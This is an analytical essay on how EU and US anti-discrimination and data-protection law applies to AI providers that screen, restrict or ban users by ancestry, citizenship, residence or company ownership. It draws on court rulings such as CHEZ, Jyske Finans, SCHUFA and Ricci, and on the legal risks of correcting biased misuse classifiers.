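In CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered the use of a district as a proxy for ethnicity. An electricity company usually hung its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In one district of Dupnitsa, where most residents were Roma, it hung them at six or seven metres, saying that people there tampered with them. Anelia Nikolova, who kept a shop in the district but was not Roma, could not read her own meter.

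The court held that she could still complain, because the measure harmed her along with the Roma residents. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges but gave them factors to weigh. The company had claimed, without evidence, that everyone knew the Roma were responsible for the tampering, which suggested it was acting on a stereotype. The judges also had to consider that the measure covered every resident, including those who had never tampered with a meter, and had stayed in place for about 25 years. If the company had chosen the district because of its residents' ethnicity, that was direct discrimination. If not, the company still had to show that no milder measure would stop the tampering.

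The Court of Justice was more lenient about identity checks in Jyske Finans (2017). A Danish lender had asked for extra proof of identity from customers whose driving licences showed a birthplace outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. One was a Danish citizen born in Bosnia. The court held that a country of birth does not by itself establish an ethnic origin, so the check was neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination. An AI provider that demands a second document from users born abroad could rely on this ruling. In principle, so could a provider that closes their accounts, although a court might examine its motives more closely.

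Slack's 2018 account closures would have been legally riskier under the directive than under Section 1981. Slack apparently had no interest in anyone's ancestry, so a plaintiff in the United States would have had to prove a discriminatory intent that probably did not exist. Under the directive, a customer in Finland could have argued that a rule that closed accounts over old logins from Iran mainly affected people of Iranian ethnicity and was unnecessary. Slack would have had difficulty proving that the rule was necessary, because it soon switched to blocking current connections from Iran instead.

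The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also requires a company to have special grounds, such as explicit consent, to process data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. The regulation does not list nationality as sensitive, but the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be sensitive if someone could infer a listed trait from it. A provider that uses names and language to guess ethnicity is therefore handling sensitive data, even if it never stores a field called "ethnicity".

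The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, for instance because a contract requires them, the company must normally let the person reach a human, state her case and contest the result. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An AI provider might therefore still be subject to the restriction even if an employee clicks "confirm" on every ban based on its risk score.

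Losing access to a chatbot may not be significant enough. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts was significant enough because the drivers lost their income. A programmer whose business depends on Claude Code has a similar argument, but someone who used a free account to plan holidays probably doesn't.

### Correcting unequal results

An AI provider that finds its classifier harsher on one ethnic group would presumably want to fix it, but Banks and colleagues argue that American law may soon hinder this. Disparate impact claims are the main legal tool against unequal results that nobody intended, but they are getting weaker. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional because they push employers to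 make decisions based on race.

They worry more about two Supreme Court decisions. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than Black ones. The Court held that discarding the results discriminated against those who had done well. In Louisiana v. Callais (April 2026), the Court sharply narrowed when the Voting Rights Act can justify considering race in drawing electoral districts, and focused on evidence of intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues describe an employer that finds its screening software favours white applicants and retrains it to narrow the gap. Under the reasoning of these cases, a court could treat the retraining as racial discrimination.

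Banks and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prediction. Callais concerned electoral maps, and opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel do not bind courts. Ricci may also be narrower than it looks, because the firefighters had spent months studying for an exam that the city then discarded. Banks and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that removing bias from a model does not classify anyone by race.

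When a provider corrects uneven error rates in misuse screening, its legal risk depends largely on what it changes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1.5 percent of harmless requests from users of Chinese descent and 0.5 percent of those from everyone else. The provider might find that the classifier reacts to Chinese surnames, which don't help it catch misuse, and retrain it to ignore them. That seems fairly safe, because everyone would then face the same classifier and threshold, and the provider could defend the change on accuracy alone. If the provider instead set a more lenient threshold for users of Chinese descent, it would treat two identical requests differently because of ancestry. Section 1981 also protects the users held to the stricter threshold, and in 2024 a federal appeals court applied it against a fund that gave grants only to businesses owned by Black women.

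Even the first correction requires the provider to measure error rates by group. A cautious lawyer might advise against creating that record, which would be a bad result. Measuring error rates and acting on them carries some legal risk, whereas not measuring them carries little under Section 1981 or the Unruh Act, since neither generally covers unintended effects. Measuring by language or country is legally safer than measuring by ancestry and would catch many of the same errors.

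### Four kinds of ban

The table applies these rules to a complete ban on four different grounds. The middle column assumes that no government has ordered the ban.

| Ban based on | US federal order | Private provider, users in the US | Private provider, users in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Almost certainly unlawful | Clearly unlawful | Clearly unlawful |
| Citizenship | Often lawful, if a statute authorises it | Very probably unlawful in California, unsettled elsewhere | Unsettled |
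| Residence | Usually lawful | Clearly lawful, unless it is a cover for ancestry | Lawful for countries outside the EU, mostly unlawful between EU countries |
| Company ownership | Usually lawful | Probably lawful, unsettled if the owners' own citizenship counts | Probably lawful |

No provider is known to ban people by ancestry, and one that did would lose a Section 1981 suit in any American state. The more realistic danger is that a provider screens by a proxy for ancestry, such as surnames. Blocking Chinese surnames in order to keep out people of Chinese descent would be disparate treatment, because the provider intends to exclude them. But if a classifier began flagging those surnames without the provider intending it, an American user would probably have no claim until the provider found out and chose to keep using surnames as a signal.

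The legality of a citizenship ban is the least settled of the four. The Race Equality Directive excludes nationality, but the EU's 2018 regulation on geo-blocking forbids many online traders from refusing customers because of their nationality or residence. It defines customers to include people who live in the EU, whatever their citizenship. A Chinese citizen living in Lyon could therefore argue that a provider based in Ireland may not refuse her because of her citizenship. But a court might read the regulation more narrowly, because its main purpose is to stop traders from dividing the EU's own market.

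Lists of supported countries are much easier to defend legally. Neither Section 1981 nor the Unruh Act mentions residence, and neither covers people in Shanghai. Sanctions also require American companies to refuse many services to some places. The legal trouble starts when a provider infers residence from something else. If Anthropic closed a San Diego resident's account because she uploaded a Russian passport, it might say it was enforcing a location rule, but she could answer that it had treated her worse because of her citizenship.

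Anthropic's ownership rule concerns companies. It excludes a subsidiary whose parent has its headquarters in Beijing, whatever anyone's ancestry or citizenship. A provider that considers who the shareholders are as people could violate section 51.5 of California's Civil Code, which forbids a business to refuse to trade with a company in the state because of its stockholders' ancestry, national origin or citizenship. The woman who moved from Shenzhen to California and owns her startup outright can use Claude under Anthropic's published rule. If a reviewer treated her Chinese citizenship as Chinese control and closed the account, her company would have a good claim.
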